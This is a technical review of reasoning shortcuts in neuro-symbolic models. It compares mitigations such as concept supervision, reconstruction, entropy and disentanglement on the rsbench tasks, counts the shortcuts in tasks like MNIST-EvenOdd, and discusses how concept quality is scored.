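# Comparing mitigations for reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models: benchmarks, experiments and results

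## Reasoning shortcuts and the mitigations being compared

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logical or arithmetical rules. In neuro-symbolic prediction systems, a neural network called the concept extractor turns a raw input, such as an image, into symbolic properties called concepts, such as the value of a handwritten digit or the presence of a red light. A fixed set of rules, called the knowledge, then turns the concepts into a label, the system's final output. This approach is appealing because the output respects the rules, engineers can reuse the extractor in other tasks, and users can trace each decision back to readable concepts.

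Training data usually include only the labels, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. The extractor therefore learns concepts only through their effect on the label, so it can learn the wrong concepts and still produce the right labels, a failure called a reasoning shortcut.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard illustration, a car whose extractor looks for red lights, green lights and pedestrians, and whose rules make it stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the extractor mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops every time it should. But if the same extractor is used in an ambulance, with an added rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when a person steps into the road, even though the rules and all the training labels were correct.

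The confusion does no harm if the car is only used to make stop-or-go decisions under the original rules. It matters when the concepts are also used for something else, such as explaining those decisions. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would refer to a red light that isn't there.

The definition is short. Write $g$ for the true concepts behind an input, $\alpha(g)$ for the concepts that the extractor predicts, and $\beta$ for the function by which the rules turn concepts into a label. The map $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and yet

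$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training distribution.}$$

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut this way, and also lets $\alpha$ return a probability distribution over concepts. Under this definition, a model has a shortcut even if it reads every training combination correctly and makes mistakes only on combinations missing from the training data. Under the narrower 2023 definition, a shortcut is a concept distribution that fits the training labels as well as any other but does not match the true concepts.

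Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe the same idea as a constraint problem with more than one solution. If the only constraint on two images is that their digits sum to 3, a system can classify the 1 as a 2 and the 2 as a 1 and still satisfy it. Takemura et al. trace shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules.

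A network can satisfy the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such trivial satisfaction as a separate problem from a reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts contribute to the network's predictions but have the wrong meanings.

### How three frameworks use the rules

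Most comparisons of mitigations run on three frameworks, which differ in where the rules enter.

DeepProbLog (DPL) keeps the rules exact and treats the concepts as uncertain. The extractor assigns a probability $p(c \mid x)$ to each concept vector $c$ given the input $x$, and the probability of a label $y$ is the total probability of the concept vectors that satisfy the rules $K$ together with $y$:

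$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c \,:\, (c,\,y)\, \models\, K} p(c \mid x).$$

Training adjusts the network to make the annotated labels as probable as possible. (The formula needs a normalising constant if a concept vector is compatible with several labels.)

In the driving example, suppose the extractor gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian probability 0.2, independently. "Stop" is compatible with both being present (0.18), only the red light (0.72) and only the pedestrian (0.02), so its probability is the sum, 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities, so that the pedestrian gets 0.9 and the red light 0.2, gives the same sum. The training loss is therefore identical and does not favor either reading.

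The Semantic Loss (SL) moves the rules from the model into the training objective. It adds a weighted penalty, the negative logarithm of the sum above, to an ordinary classification loss. The penalty is zero when the extractor puts all its probability on concept vectors consistent with the true label. In the version Marconato and colleagues built for their 2023 experiments, an extra neural layer predicts the label from the extractor's raw concept scores, so the rules are not used at test time and the predicted label does not have to follow from the concepts.

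Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) use fuzzy logic, in which truth is a degree between 0 and 1 and each logical connective is an arithmetic operation. For example, "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a + b - ab$. Training maximises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the true label satisfy the rules. At test time, the system takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rules given those concepts.

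In the driving frame the fuzzy "or" also comes to 0.92, but the values do not always agree, because fuzzy logic can give different values to two logically equivalent rules. The differences disappear when the extractor puts all its probability on one concept vector. Marconato and colleagues proved that in this case, for tasks in which the true concepts determine the label, a shortcut that achieves the best possible training loss in DPL also achieves it in SL and LTN. Changing the framework therefore does not remove such a shortcut, although it may change how often training ends up in one.

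### Four causes

The 2023 analysis identified four causes, and each corresponds to a part of the condition $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$.

The rules determine $\beta$. For example, with two binary concepts and the label $2C_1 + C_2$, each of the four possible concept pairs has its own label, so a model that predicts every label correctly must also predict every concept correctly. If the label is instead "$C_1$ or $C_2$", three of the four pairs share a label, and a model can confuse those three without getting any label wrong.

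The training data determine which $g$ the condition has to hold for. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues uses an addition task with two training examples, a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5. An extractor that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes the shortcut, because the first fixes the 5 and the remaining digits then follow one by one. Even complete data do not always remove shortcuts. In the driving example, the confused model gives the right label for every possible combination of lights and pedestrians.

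The loss matters because the condition requires only that the labels match. In the two-example task, an extractor can also satisfy the condition by reading both the 2 and the 5 as 4, the 3 as 1, and the 4 as 5. This merges two different digits into one concept, and a loss that measures only labels does not penalize the merger.

The architecture determines which maps $\alpha$ the network can represent. A network that takes in both digit images at once can report the digits in the wrong order and still get the right sum. An unrestricted network can represent any reassignment of whole concept vectors.

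A reasoning shortcut can arise only if its labels agree with the rules on the training data, the loss does not penalise it, and the network can express it. Remedies as different as extra rules and a smaller network can therefore target the same problem.

### One mitigation at a time

Comparisons most often include five mitigations. Later proposals, such as prototypes (a few labelled example images that anchor each concept), partly build on them.

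Multi-task learning addresses the rules by training one extractor on several tasks that share concepts but have different rules $K^{(1)}, \dots, K^{(T)}$, minimising the average of the task losses. At the optimum, this is equivalent to training on the conjunction of all the rules, so a shortcut remains only if $\beta_t(\alpha(g)) = \beta_t(g)$ for every task $t$. For example, training on both the ordinary driving rule and the ambulance's rule would make the extractor distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because they require different actions in an emergency.

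The choice of the second task matters a good deal. For the two-example addition task, the 2026 overview considers also asking whether the first digit is greater than the second. This excludes the shortcut above but leaves another, which reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The overview recommends asking for the product instead, and states that sum and product together leave only the intended reading. This is slightly too strong for those two examples, because swapping the 4 and the 5 changes neither their sum nor their product. The two tasks therefore determine which two digits are present but not which image shows which. Adding the comparison as a third task would resolve this. The method requires someone to find such tasks and collect labels for each of them.

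An engineer can also edit the rules, for instance by adding that red and green lights never shine together. If the training data include pedestrians at green lights, a model that reports those pedestrians as red lights then breaks the new rule. The rules of addition can't be extended this way, because any extra constraint would change what addition means.

Concept supervision (C) trains some concepts on annotated values. For the set $I$ of annotated concepts it adds the term

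$$-\sum_{i \in I} \log p(C_i = g_i \mid x)$$

to the loss. Marconato and colleagues filed it in 2023 under the data, and the 2026 overview files it under the loss. Both are defensible, since the annotations are extra data that reach the network through an extra loss term. It is the most direct of the five remedies: where annotations exist, the extractor has to reproduce them. Where they don't, a flexible enough network can fit every annotated combination and still go wrong on the others. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, worked out that for an unrestricted extractor the amount of annotation needed to exclude every shortcut grows in proportion to the number of possible concept combinations, which itself grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

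Reconstruction (R) addresses the loss and needs no annotations. A second network, the decoder, has to rebuild the input from the predicted concepts $c$ and a separate style code $z$, which carries things like handwriting that do not affect the label. The added term is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(c,z) \sim p(c,z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid c, z)\big].$$

If the extractor reads both the 2 and the 5 as a 4, the decoder cannot determine which digit to draw, and the loss rises. Reconstruction therefore forces the extractor to map different true concepts to different predicted ones, assuming that concepts and style stay separate. If the style code also carried the digit's identity, the decoder could redraw the digit without using the concepts. However, reconstruction cannot ensure that the concepts are named correctly. If the extractor consistently swaps pedestrians and red lights, no information is lost,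 and the decoder learns the swapped code. Street scenes are also far harder to reconstruct than digits, because the decoder has to reproduce everything else in the frame.

The entropy term (H) is another addition to the loss, and much the cheapest. It rewards the model for using all the values of each concept about equally often:

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H\big[p(C_i)\big],$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts, $p(C_i)$ is the average prediction for concept $i$, in practice over a batch of training examples, and $H$ is the Shannon entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1. The term reaches zero only when every value is equally common. It works against extractors that squeeze many inputs into a few concept values, but a uniform spread over the wrong names satisfies it just as well as a uniform spread over the right ones. No formal result shows that it reduces the number of shortcuts.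 It can also pull in the wrong direction, because real concepts are seldom evenly distributed: pedestrians do not appear in half of all dashcam frames.

Disentanglement addresses the architecture. The extractor predicts each object's concepts from that object alone, so that the map $\alpha$ breaks up into separate maps:

$$p(C \mid G) = \prod_{j} p(C_j \mid G_j).$$

This is easy to implement for digits. The same network processes each image separately, so it can no longer swap the left and right digits. It treats every 4 the same way, so a concept annotation on one image carries over to all pairs containing that digit. Shortcuts that act on one object at a time remain possible. For example, if the label indicates whether two bits differ, an extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is perfectly disentangled and still always yields the correct label. The method also requires inputs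 that can be split into objects. For a driving scene, this takes bounding boxes or a segmentation model, and automatic segmentation introduces its own errors.

### Why label accuracy cannot settle the comparison

Accuracy on held-out data, the usual way to judge a change to a model, cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut. A shortcut produces the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training distribution, and a held-out set from the same distribution contains the same combinations. More data of the same kind do not help either. A theorem that Yang and colleagues proved in 2024, and that the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues restates, shows that if the rules leave enough ambiguity and the extractor is unrestricted, an extractor can have zero label error and arbitrarily large concept error.

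So two mitigations, one that removes every shortcut and one that removes none, can finish with the same label score.

The theoretical conditions for each mitigation describe which maps are optimal once training has fully succeeded, but training may stop short of that, particularly with a reconstruction loss on complicated images. Even at the optimum, several maps can remain, including the intended one. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, distinguishes what the symmetries of the rules permit, what the architecture can realise and what optimisation selects. Finding out what optimisation selects requires training models and examining their concepts.

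A useful test therefore uses a task known to admit shortcuts and checks the model's concepts as well as its labels. The experimenter can score the concepts against annotations withheld from training, or apply the trained extractor to a second task, like the ambulance's, where wrong concepts lead to wrong labels.

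## Choosing a test task and counting its shortcuts

A test task must admit shortcuts, and knowing exactly which ones lets researchers work out, before any training, which mitigations should remove them. Some school algebra is enough to find the shortcuts in a small task, and solvers exist for larger ones.

Most of the tasks in use come from two papers. Marconato and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on XOR, MNIST-Addition, MNIST-EvenOdd, MNIST-AddMul and BDD-OIA. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) combines two of these with six others in rsbench, a public software suite for studying shortcuts.

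### Bits and digits

The smallest task is three-bit XOR, in which the label is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. Because the network receives the bits themselves instead of pictures of them, and trains on all eight combinations, any confusion about the concepts comes from the rules and the architecture. XOR therefore cannot be used to test how well a mitigation works with images or incomplete data.

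Each input in MNIST-Addition is a pair of handwritten digit images from MNIST, a standard collection, and the label is the sum of the digits. The 42,000 training examples cover all 100 ordered pairs, so the task is good for checking whether plentiful data prevent shortcuts. It is a poor task for comparing other mitigations, because the shortcuts disappear when a single network reads each digit separately. For example, two 7s sum to 14, so a network that reads every 7 the same way can only get 14 by reading each one as 7.

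MNIST-EvenOdd keeps the addition rule but trains on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. These are four combinations of even digits (0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8) and four of odd digits (1+5, 3+7, 1+9, 3+9), each in both orders. Shortcuts remain even when the network reads each digit separately, so the task can test the other mitigations. The withheld pairs can serve as an out-of-distribution test.

MNIST-Half uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1, but the other two allow more than one reading of 2, 3 and 4. A model can therefore get some concepts right and others wrong, so the task is useful for testing whether a mitigation corrects the readings of 2, 3 and 4 without disturbing those of 0 and 1.

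MNIST-AddMul is designed to test multi-task learning. Its three digit pairs are (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3), and the model predicts their sum, their product or both. The sums allow two readings of the digits, the intended one and one that reads 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 0, 1, 4. The products determine the 0, allow the 1 and the 3 to be swapped, and allow any reading of the 2, which is only ever multiplied by 0. With a ten-way digit classifier, that makes 2 · 10 = 20 readings. Marconato and colleagues give 2 · 4, which assumes only four possible readings of the 2. Sum and product together leave only the intended reading. This is close to a best case for multi-task learning, because the second task rules out every unintended reading that the first allows, and the dataset cannot show how hard it is to find such a task for other problems.

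MNMath and MNLogic are more like task generators than fixed tasks. In MNMath the rules are a system of equations over digits, and the user chooses the number of equations and the operations. The label can be the results or just whether each equation holds, which is much weaker supervision. In their own trial, Bortolotti and colleagues asked whether $x_1 + x_2 = x_3 + x_4$ and whether $x_5 \cdot x_6 = x_7 \cdot x_8$, and remark that reading every digit as 4 solves the task. This works only for true equations, so false equations in the training data would rule it out. But an extractor that reads each digit $c$ as $9 - c$ keeps every true sum equation true and every false one false, so only the product equation rules it out.

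In MNLogic, images of 0s and 1s stand for truth values, and the label records whether they satisfy a logical formula. The formula can be random, so experimenters can measure how common shortcuts are when nobody has designed them in. For example, "($c_1$ or $c_2$) and ($c_1$ or not $c_2$)" is equivalent to $c_1$, so a model can misread the second bit and still predict every label correctly. The default formula is XOR. If one shared network reads every bit, three-bit XOR has no shortcut, because swapping every 0 and 1 changes the parity, but with two or four bits the same swap leaves every label correct.

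### Objects and street scenes

Kand-Logic's images are styled after Kandinsky's paintings. Each input consists of two or more small images (three in the ready-made data), and each image contains three objects. Each object is a square, triangle or circle and is red, blue or yellow. The label is positive if the images all have the same colour pattern or all have the same shape pattern, for example if every image has exactly two objects of the same colour.

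This rule only compares colours with each other, so a model can rename the three colours in any of 3! = 6 ways, rename the shapes in 6 ways, and exchange the roles of colour and shape. At least 6 · 6 · 2 = 72 readings therefore fit all the labels, even with complete data and an extractor that handles each object separately. Mitigations that add data or disentangle the objects should help little here.

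CLE4EVR consists of computer-rendered 3D scenes whose objects vary in number, size, shape, colour and material. By default, a scene is positive if two objects have the same shape and colour. Objects may hide one another, so the task also tests perception. Bortolotti and colleagues state that if training covers all colours and shapes, the only remaining shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another. However, the default rule again checks only for sameness, so a model that consistently swaps colours can still label every scene correctly, even with complete data.

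BDD-OIA is the only task here that uses real street photographs, taken from dashcam footage, which makes it the best evidence about practical use. The model predicts which of four actions are possible (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) from 21 binary concepts such as red lights, pedestrians and solid lane lines. It is a weaker test of concepts because it has no out-of-distribution data and its concept annotations are uneven. Annotators marked the most common concept in 7,805 frames and the rarest in 150. Marconato and colleagues also found many frames in which a left turn is possible but the concepts that would justify it are annotated as absent, so a model that predicted those concepts correctly would score lower.

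SDD-OIA is a synthetic replacement with the same actions, concepts and default rules. Its generator picks the actions, then picks concepts that imply them, and then renders a crossroads that shows those concepts. Experimenters can therefore choose which combinations a model sees in training, and can test it under the ambulance's rules. The images are less realistic, so a mitigation that works on rendered crossroads may still fail on photographs.

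### What rsbench supplies

The suite has generators for five of its eight tasks. A short configuration file sets the rules, the number of examples and the concept combinations allowed in training. The generator can put the remaining combinations into an out-of-distribution test. Each generated example includes its true concepts, which are used for scoring but not for ordinary training. The rules are logical formulas in a standard file format that solvers can read directly.

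| Task | Generator | Training | Validation | Test | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | no | 2,940 | 840 | 420 | 1,080 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | no | 6,720 | 1,920 | 960 | 5,040 |
| MNMath, MNLogic, CLE4EVR | yes | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice |
| Kand-Logic | yes | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none ready-made |
| BDD-OIA | no | 16,082 | 2,270 | 4,572 | none |
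| SDD-OIA | yes | 6,820 | 1,464 | 1,464 | 1,000 |

### The counting rule

If the extractor always commits to one answer, only finitely many maps $\alpha$ from true to predicted concepts keep every training label correct, and one can count them:

$$\#\{\alpha \in \mathcal{A} : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training distribution}\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of maps the architecture can represent. The intended map always passes, so the number of shortcuts is the count minus one.

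The count has a simple closed form if the extractor is unrestricted and the training data contain every combination. Let $C_y$ be the set of concept vectors with label $y$. The extractor may send each vector in $C_y$ to any vector in $C_y$, and it may choose separately for each, which gives $|C_y|^{|C_y|}$ possibilities for that label and

$$\prod_y |C_y|^{|C_y|}$$

in total. Perfect reconstruction forbids sending two different vectors to the same place. The extractor can then only shuffle the vectors within each $C_y$, and the count falls to

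$$\prod_y |C_y|!\,.$$

Three-bit XOR has four vectors with label 0 and four with label 1. Without mitigation, $4^4 \cdot 4^4$ = 65,536 maps fit, and with perfect reconstruction, $4! \cdot 4!$ = 576 fit. Concept labels also reduce the count. If $\nu_y$ of the vectors in $C_y$ are fully annotated, the exponent drops to $|C_y| - \nu_y$, or the factorial to $(|C_y| - \nu_y)!$ with reconstruction. Annotating one vector for each XOR label leaves 4,096 maps, or 36 with reconstruction. To leave only one map, an experimenter must annotate all eight vectors without reconstruction, or six with it.

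The count rises quickly when combinations are missing from the training set. Each combination in the set contributes a factor of $|C_y|$, but each absent one contributes a factor equal to the total number of concept vectors, since the extractor can map it to any of them. With only one XOR example, $4 \cdot 8^7$ maps fit the data, which is more than eight million.

On MNIST-Addition, the complete-data formula gives about $5 \times 10^{78}$ maps, and perfect reconstruction still leaves about $10^{49}$. Using one shared digit classifier leaves a single map, so on this task the architecture rules out shortcuts that even a perfect extra loss term would leave. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues calculate $7^7 \cdot 280^{280} \cdot (7^7 \cdot 57^{57})^2$ maps, a number with 904 digits.

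### MNIST-EvenOdd by hand

An unrestricted extractor can read the 16 training pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd in $63^8$ (about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$) ways that get every sum right. Using one shared digit classifier makes the number small enough to list them all.

Suppose the classifier reads 4 as some digit $a$. Since 4+6 has to give 10, it must read 6 as $10 - a$. It must then read 0 as $a - 4$ because 0+6 = 6, 8 as $12 - a$ because 4+8 = 12, and 2 as $a - 2$ because 2+8 = 10. All of these must lie between 0 and 9, so $a$ can be any digit from 4 to 9. The odd digits work the same way. If the classifier reads 9 as $b$, it must read 1, 3, 5 and 7 as $10 - b$, $12 - b$, $b - 4$ and $b - 2$, and $b$ can also be any digit from 4 to 9.

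| Reading of 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 become | Reading of 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (intended) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 9 (intended) | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 8 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 7 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 6 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 8 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 9 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 4 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

No training sum mixes even and odd digits, so any row on the left can be combined with any row on the right. This gives 6 · 6 = 36 maps, of which one is intended and 35 are shortcuts.

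In their 2023 appendix, Marconato and colleagues wrongly give the count as 7 · 7 = 49. They start from ten possible readings of 8 and reject 0, 1 and 3, but reading 8 as 3 works (last row on the left). Two of the readings they keep fail, because reading 8 as 2 would require reading 4 as 10, and reading 8 as 9 would require reading 0 as −1. The error doesn't affect their experiments, but reading 8 as 3 is half of the task's most important shortcut.

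That shortcut combines the two bottom rows. It swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8, and 4 with 9. The labels stay correct because every training pair happens to contain one digit below 5 and one digit of at least 5, so one goes up by five, the other goes down by five, and the sum does not change. The swap also changes every digit's parity.

### Predicting what each mitigation should do

The list of 36 maps makes it possible to predict the effect of each mitigation, assuming that training reaches an optimum.

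| Change to MNIST-EvenOdd, with a shared digit classifier | Maps left |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| No two digits may share a reading | 2 |
| No two digit pairs may share a reading | 4 |
| Concept labels for the 4 | 6 |
| Concept labels for the 4 and the 9 | 1 |
| Concept labels for the 4, and no two digits may share a reading | 1 |
| Product as a second task | 1 |
| One more training sum, 0+1 | 1 |

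Eight of the twelve rows in the list of readings merge some digits. In the second row on the left, for example, 4 and 6 both become 5. The top and bottom rows on each side merge none, but pairing a top row with a bottom row merges even digits with odd ones. With the top row on the left and the bottom row on the right, for example, 6 and 1 both become 6. Forbidding merged digits therefore leaves two maps, the intended one and the full swap. Reconstruction can be expected to do no better, because it does not test whether the names are right.

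In practice, reconstruction is a little weaker, because the decoder in the 2023 experiments redraws both digits of a pair at once and so only needs different pairs to be read differently. For example, one map reads the odd digits correctly but reads 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 as 4, 6, 8, 2, 4. It merges 0 and 8, but in training 0 only appears next to a 6, which the extractor reads as 2, and 8 never appears next to a 6. The decoder can therefore use the neighbouring digit to decide which of the two to draw. Reconstruction fails to rule out two such maps, which brings the total to four.

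The entropy term should lead to the same two maps as a ban on merged digits. Merging digits always lowers the entropy of the readings, while renaming them leaves it unchanged, so the intended map and the full swap tie for the best entropy score among the 36 maps. R and H cannot distinguish these two maps, either alone or together.

Concept labels for one even digit and one odd digit are enough to fix the reading of every digit, because the reading of any even digit determines $a$ and the reading of any odd digit determines $b$. Marconato and colleagues chose the 4 and the 9. If another mitigation already forbids merged digits, labels for just one digit are enough. This is a reason to expect C combined with R or H to work better than any of the three alone.

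The last row of the table uses no concept labels. The sum 0+1 = 1 requires $(a - 4) + (10 - b) = 1$, so $b = a + 5$, which is possible only for $a = 4$ and $b = 9$. Adding this one kind of training pair, labeled only with its sum, would therefore remove all 35 shortcuts. If an experimenter can collect new data, it is worth looking for such a pair before paying for annotations.

### Counting with a solver

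Listing maps by hand is impractical for larger tasks, and the closed forms do not cover extractors that read concepts separately. The rsbench tool countrss handles these cases. It represents a map as a table of yes/no entries, one for each pair of true and predicted concept values. It then builds a logical formula requiring that each true value map to exactly one predicted value and that every training example get the right label. Users can add constraints to describe the architecture or the annotated concepts. A model counter, a solver that counts a formula's solutions instead of finding one, then counts the maps that satisfy the formula, exactly for small tasks and approximately for larger ones.

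Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two three-bit formulas. With complete data, they report 6 shortcuts for AND (the label is 1 only if all three bits are 1) and 24 for XOR. Both counts include the intended map, so the true numbers of shortcuts are 5 and 23. For AND, a model can only reorder the three bits, which gives 3! = 6 maps. For XOR, it can also flip any two of the bits, or none, which gives 6 · 4 = 24.

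With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. For AND, it is 48 if the example's label is 1 and 336 if the label is 0. A model can read each bit as it is, flip it, always answer 0, or always answer 1. Combined with the six orders of the bits, this gives $6 \cdot 4^3$ = 384 possible maps. A positive AND example requires all three readings to be 1, which is true of only $6 \cdot 2^3$ = 48 maps. A negative example rules out only those 48, so the model learns very little from it.

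The choice of maps to count matters more than one might expect. It can even reverse the order of two tasks:

| Extractor (complete data, intended map included) | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 823,543 | 65,536 |
| Unrestricted, with perfect reconstruction | 5,040 | 576 |
| Reads bits separately, in any order (countrss) | 6 | 24 |
| One shared reader, in fixed order | 1 | 1 |

AND is the more ambiguous task in the first two rows, but XOR is in the third. A count is therefore informative only about models with the architecture it assumes.

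### Certifying that no shortcut exists

A designer who only needs to know whether a task has any shortcuts can use the 2026 procedure of Takemura and colleagues. It uses answer-set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists every solution to a set of rules. The readings of the digits are the unknowns, and the training sums are the constraints. If the solver finds only the intended reading, the task has no shortcuts, and Takemura and colleagues proved that this conclusion is always correct for the readings searched. If the solver finds others, a second procedure adds constraints one at a time until only the intended reading is left, which takes at most one round per alternative reading.

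In principle, this question is easier than counting shortcuts with countrss, because one counterexample is enough to show that a task has shortcuts, while a count has to include them all. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is shortcut-free is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. Neither problem has a known method that stays fast on all large tasks. Finding the smallest set of constraints that repairs a task is NP-hard.

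They also examined a quick test, which is to exchange two concept values and see whether the constraints still hold. If they do, the task has a shortcut, but a task can still have one when every such exchange breaks a constraint, as they show with an example from modular arithmetic. MNIST-EvenOdd is another example, because exchanging any two digits breaks at least one of its eight sums, but exchanging all five pairs at once breaks none.

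The analysis normally considers only one-to-one maps, in which no two digits share a reading, although the procedure can also search the others. In MNIST-Half, if the possible readings are 0 to 4, the intended map is the only one-to-one map that fits the four sums. Two more maps fit if digits can share a reading. One maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3, and the other maps them to 4, 1 and 2, so that 3 has the same reading as 1. Checking only one-to-one maps would therefore find no shortcuts in MNIST-Half, but a trained network could still learn one, because nothing in ordinary training prevents digits from sharing a reading.

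The same ambiguity affects an example in the paper. Four images show the digits 0 to 3, and the only constraints are that the first and last sum to 3 and that the middle two do too. Eight one-to-one maps satisfy these constraints. Fixing the second image as a 1 leaves two of them, not four as Takemura and colleagues write. Four is the number when merging is allowed.

### What the counts assume

All the counts assume that each input determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The first assumption fails if a digit is illegible or a truck hides the pedestrian. Bortolotti and colleagues exclude BDD-OIA from the tasks that countrss can handle because it does not satisfy these assumptions, so the 904-digit figure is best taken as a sign that the rules are very ambiguous. The reconstruction counts also assume that the style code carries no information about the concepts.

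The model's list of concept values also has to match the true one. MNIST-Half has three fitting maps if the classifier outputs only the digits 0 to 4, but six if it has the usual ten outputs.

The counts cover only extractors that give each combination of concepts one definite reading, whatever the handwriting. The 36 maps therefore exclude a network that reads upright 4s correctly and slanted ones as 9s, as well as one that divides its probability between two readings. Marconato and colleagues proved that for probabilistic frameworks such as DPL and SL, any blend of two optimal readings is also optimal, so two fitting maps imply infinitely many solutions in theory. DPL and SL cannot represent all of these, because they predict each concept independently. If the concepts do not determine the label, there can also be optimal solutions that are not blends of definite readings, and removing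 every counted shortcut would not remove those.

Finally, the counts do not show how likely training is to reach each map. Gradient descent may reach the same few maps almost every time, and these may not include the intended one. So although 35 of the 36 maps for MNIST-EvenOdd are shortcuts, a network's chance of learning the right digits is not necessarily 1 in 36.

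## Scoring concepts and selecting models

Researchers usually compute an F1 score, a confusion matrix and a measure called concept collapse to see which interpretation of the concepts a trained model has learned. Each can miss a shortcut or misdescribe one.

### Label F1 and concept F1

The F1 score of a class rewards a model for finding the true cases of that class and penalises false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{correct predictions of the class}}{\text{all predictions of the class} + \text{all true cases of the class}}.$$

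Suppose a car should stop in 40 of 100 frames and go in the other 60. A model outputs "stop" 50 times and is right 35 times, so its F1 for "stop" is 70/90, or 78 on a scale of 100. It outputs "go" the other 50 times and is right 45 times, so its F1 for "go" is 90/110, or 82. The label F1 is the plain average of the two, 80. Concept F1 is the same calculation over concept values, such as the ten digits.

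On BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, the score is the F1 for "present", averaged over the four actions or the 21 concepts. A model that reports a concept in every frame gets an F1 of 67 if the concept is present in half of them, so a concept F1 of 49 on driving scenes can be worse than always answering "present". The baseline is lower for digits, where random guessing scores about 10. A digit score near 0 is worse than guessing and usually means that the model misnames the digits consistently.

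In 2023, Marconato and colleagues suggested as a rule of thumb that a concept F1 below 95 on MNIST-EvenOdd typically indicates a shortcut. The threshold doesn't apply to the street photographs in BDD-OIA, where even an extractor that they trained on all the concept labels reached only 60.

A model's concept score can also depend on which output is scored. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) scores the extractor's raw output in its main comparisons, and separately scores the most probable concepts given the predicted label. Suppose an extractor gives a red light probability 0.4 and a pedestrian 0.3, independently. Its raw output predicts that neither is present. Given the label "stop", at least one must be present, and the most probable combination is a red light alone. If there was a red light, the second score counts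 it as a correct prediction even though the rules supplied it.

### The confusion matrix and concept collapse

A concept confusion matrix has a row for each true value and a column for each predicted value. Here is one for 30 coloured objects:

| True colour | Read as red | Read as yellow | Read as blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The F1 scores for the three colours are 100, 0 and 67, so the concept F1 is 56. This score indicates a problem, and the matrix shows that the model classifies yellow as blue.

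Concept collapse measures this kind of merging. Bortolotti and colleagues define it as

$$1 - \frac{p}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of columns and $p$ is the number of columns with at least one entry. The model above uses two of three colours, so its collapse is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

Collapse does not detect shortcuts that rename concepts without merging them. The full swap on MNIST-EvenOdd, which exchanges 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, uses all ten digits, so its collapse is 0, the best possible value, even though its concept F1 is 0, the worst. Concept F1 can also be 0 when a model has merged digits beyond recovery, so a score of 0 does not distinguish such merging from a pure renaming, which an engineer could undo afterwards. The confusion matrix shows which has happened.

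In their own trial of MNLogic, Bortolotti and colleagues trained DPL on four-bit XOR with a separate reader for each bit. Over five seeds, label F1 was 99 and collapse only 0.01, but the model read just 51% of the bits correctly. They take this to mean that training has no preference between the intended reading and the shortcut. However, if some runs had read every bit correctly and others had flipped every bit, the accuracies would have varied far more than the reported standard deviation of 6 points. Each run probably read about half the bits correctly. Of the eight combinations of flips that preserve the parity of four bits, six flip exactly two.

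The collapse formula also counts a column as used even if it has only one entry. On MNMath, DPL had a concept accuracy of 11%, a concept F1 of 3 and a collapse of 0.01. A model that always answered with the same digit would have an accuracy of about 10% and an F1 of about 2, so DPL may have given one answer nearly all the time and the others just often enough for their columns to count as used.

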